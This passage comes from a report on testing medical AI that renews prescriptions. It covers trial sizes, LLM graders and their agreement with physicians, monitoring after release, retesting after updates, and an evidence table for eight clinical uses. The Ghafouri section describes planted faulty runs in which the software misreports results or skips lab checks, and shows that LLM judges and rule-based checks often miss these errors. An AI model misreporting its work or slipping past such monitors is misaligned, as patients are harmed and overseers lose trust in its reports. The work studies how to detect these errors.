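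The two groups together would need about 33,000 people, more than three times as many as the Penda trial enrolled. Randomising clinicians instead of patients would require more people, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. If each clinician had 100 patients in the trial and their outcomes were only slightly alike (an intraclass correlation of 0.01), the trial would need 1.99 times as many people (1 + 99 × 0.01), or nearly 33,000 in each group. A renewal service could avoid much of this increase by randomising individual patients.

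Setting the margin means deciding how much harm to tolerate, and patients should have a say in it. Software that only just met the 0.5-point margin could cause 100 extra failures among 20,000 patients. That might be acceptable if the software also reached many people who would otherwise run out of tablets, but the trial would have to enrol such people and analyse their results separately.

Researchers also have to decide which outcomes to measure. McKinney and colleagues describe a tension between outcomes that are easy to attribute to a model and those that matter most. The timing of a prescription renewal depends on the software, while a death can have many other causes. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends trials at several centres in ordinary practice that measure the same outcomes and give priority to safety and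 errors. Using the same outcomes would also let researchers combine trials that are too small on their own.

A trial of this size would still miss rare harms. If the software caused one death in every 10,000 patients, 16,500 patients would include one or two such deaths, and nobody could tell them from deaths that would have happened anyway.

### Models that grade other models

Physicians cannot read 30,000 answers every time a company changes its software, so researchers increasingly use language models as graders. To test how well this works, Buckley and colleagues collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models in seven studies. They then had leading models grade the answers with the same scoring rules.

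The models' scores often differed from the physicians' scores and from one another. On one set of diagnostic cases, physicians' scores were within 10% of each other for 67% of answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores were that close to the physicians' for 68% of answers, but those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were for only 28% to 30%. A company could therefore change its published results considerably by choosing a different model as the grader.

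Buckley and colleagues' solution is PrecepTron, an openly available model that they trained further on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. This raised its agreement with physicians on the same diagnostic cases from 46% to 61%. On three of five tasks, PrecepTron agreed with physicians at least as well as they agreed with each other. It also reproduced the main findings of five published studies, and it is small enough for a hospital to run without sending patients' records elsewhere.

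However, PrecepTron did not match the level of agreement among physicians on the management cases, which are closest to prescribing. It also copies the standards of the physicians who supplied its examples. If they tended to overlook a missing kidney test, PrecepTron probably would too.

Planted errors provide a stricter test, because the researcher knows exactly what is wrong. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) took 193 correct runs of tasks in a simulated health record and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error. The errors included ordering treatment for the wrong patient, giving a dose ten times too high, skipping a required laboratory check and misreporting a result. Six freely downloadable models then judged whether each run was safe.

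The graders' performance depended mainly on what information they were given. Given only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell them from the faulty ones. Given every action, the data from the record and the software's reasoning, they caught 84% of the faulty runs on average and flagged about 6% of the correct ones. But they caught only 49% of the misreported results. In nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri read, the grader had noted that the reported value contradicted the record. MedGemma, a model trained for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five graders caught them all.

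The simulation's original grader, a set of fixed rules, caught 91% of the errors but accepted all 38 runs in which the software had skipped a laboratory check. It checked only the order, not the steps that led to it, so it would also have accepted a metformin renewal without a kidney test. Ghafouri wrote a second program that checked those steps. Combined with a majority vote of the six models, it caught 97% of the planted errors.

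That figure is probably optimistic, because the same researcher chose the errors and wrote the rules. Every correct run had passed the second program before entering the study, so the results do not show how many false alarms that program would raise in a hospital.

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. If 100 of 10,000 renewals were faulty, Ghafouri's best single grader would flag about 340, but only about 85 of those would be faulty. It would miss the other 15 faulty renewals. Checking 340 renewals is still much quicker than checking 10,000, so such a grader could help choose which cases physicians should read.

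Adding graders helps less than one might expect. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) had five models score medical answers for seven kinds of harm and used the middle score. One model's scores for inaccurate information averaged only 40% of the panel's mean. Taking the middle score prevents one lenient grader from deciding the result, but it does not help when most of the panel makes the same mistake. Combining Ghafouri's six graders worked only slightly better than the best one alone, because their errors largely overlapped. McKinney and colleagues advise using the same grader throughout a study, choosing one from a different model family than the model under test, and having people check a sample of its scores.

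### After release and after every update

Utah already requires Doctronic to send the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy its approval and agreement rates, information about complaints, and excerpts from a random sample of cases every month. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, Doctronic's performance results must also go to the state's medical board, which lets the pilot's strongest critics examine them.

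Incident reports miss many harms, so a stronger system would match prescription renewals with hospital admissions and deaths, and include phone calls to a random sample of patients a month later. The state could then compare people who renewed through the software with similar people who renewed through a clinic. A higher admission rate among the software's users would be a reason to investigate, although they might have been sicker to begin with.

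An update to the model can make all this evidence out of date. Researchers can specify a locked version for a study, as McKinney and colleagues suggest, but a company cannot keep the same version indefinitely, because its supplier may withdraw the model and known faults need to be fixed.

When a company updates a model, it can test the new version on cases the old one has already decided. Suppose physicians have found no serious error in 30,000 of the old version's renewal decisions. If the new version makes the same decision in 29,700 of those cases, physicians need to review only the 300 that changed. They should look at individual cases as well as the average, because a new version can score higher overall but do worse for some patients. In 1,000 cases, for example, it might correct 12 of the old version's errors and introduce seven others, all involving patients with failing kidneys.

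Another weakness of stored cases is that they contain patients' answers to the old version's questions, so a replay might not reveal if the new version had stopped asking about hospital stays. The company would also need simulated patients who disclose a fact only when asked. It could then run the new version on current requests without using its decisions, and have physicians examine every case where the two versions differ. The company should repeat these tests whenever it changes the model's instructions or the source of its patient data.

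Nobody could repeat a trial of 33,000 patients every time the model is updated, so a trial should test the whole service, including its fixed rules, its referrals to physicians and its procedure for retesting. Smaller tests could then show whether an updated model performs at least as well as the previous one within that service.

### Matching the evidence to the use

The table applies these methods to eight uses. When a model gives advice, the patient or clinician makes the decision. For a test result, supervised use means a clinician checks the clinic's message before it goes to the patient, and autonomous use means the message goes out unchecked.

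No regulator has adopted these requirements. They rest on a judgement that a serious error rate of 1 in 1,000 might be tolerable where harm is usually mild and reversible, but that more dangerous uses need a limit of 1 in 10,000. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 error-free cases. Each level also requires the evidence for the levels before it, and every use needs monitoring and retesting. The facts required for renewals include those that the Utah Medical Board wants reassessed at every renewal: the dose, side effects, contraindications, new interactions and whether the drug still works.

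| Use | Harm if wrong | Can it be undone? | Facts required | Before advice | Before supervised use | Before autonomous use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a routine test result | False reassurance or needless worry | Usually, if someone corrects it in time | The result, its normal range, earlier results, the reason for the test | Written tests and a trial of what readers understand | Silent running on the clinic's own results | 3,000 checked messages without a serious error |
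| Triage | A missed emergency | Often not | How the symptoms began and changed, vital signs, pregnancy, current drugs | A trial with real users that includes emergencies | Silent running beside triage nurses, with follow-up of patients | A randomised trial with health outcomes, and 30,000 followed-up cases without a missed emergency |
| Proposing a management plan | A missing test or the wrong treatment | Sometimes | History, examination, test results, drugs, allergies | Tests on consecutive real cases that count omissions | A randomised trial with health outcomes, and planted errors to test the reviewers | A separate randomised trial for each condition |
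| Renewing a low-risk drug, such as a hay fever tablet | Side effects, or a missed change in the illness | Usually, by stopping the drug | The board's list, plus allergies | Written tests with important facts missing | Silent running, and planted errors to test the reviewers | 3,000 checked renewals without a serious error |
| Renewing a drug that needs blood tests, such as metformin | Hospital treatment or death | Only if someone notices early | The board's list, recent kidney results from a record, new illnesses | Simulated patients who disclose facts only when asked, then real users | Silent running, checked against full health records | 30,000 renewals of that drug, checked the same way, without a serious error, and a randomised trial with health outcomes |
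| Starting a low-risk drug, such as an acne cream | Irritated skin and weeks without the right treatment | Usually | Clear photographs, pregnancy, allergies, past treatments | Comparison with dermatologists on consecutive patients | Silent running, with follow-up of patients' skin | A randomised trial of whether skin improves, and 3,000 followed-up patients without serious harm |
| Starting a drug that needs blood tests, such as lisinopril | A swollen airway, kidney injury or harm to a fetus | Sometimes | Repeated blood pressure readings, kidney function, potassium, pregnancy, past reactions, other drugs | Tests that change or remove one decisive fact, then real users | Silent running with full records, then a randomised trial with health outcomes | A randomised trial of the software alone, and 30,000 followed-up patients without a serious error |
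| Starting a high-risk drug, such as apixaban | A fatal bleed, or a stroke if the patient wrongly goes without | Often not | A confirmed diagnosis, kidney function, blood count, past bleeding, other drugs, planned operations | Comparison with specialists on consecutive patients, with planted errors | A randomised trial that counts strokes and major bleeds | A larger trial of the software alone, powered to detect a small rise in strokes, major bleeds or deaths |
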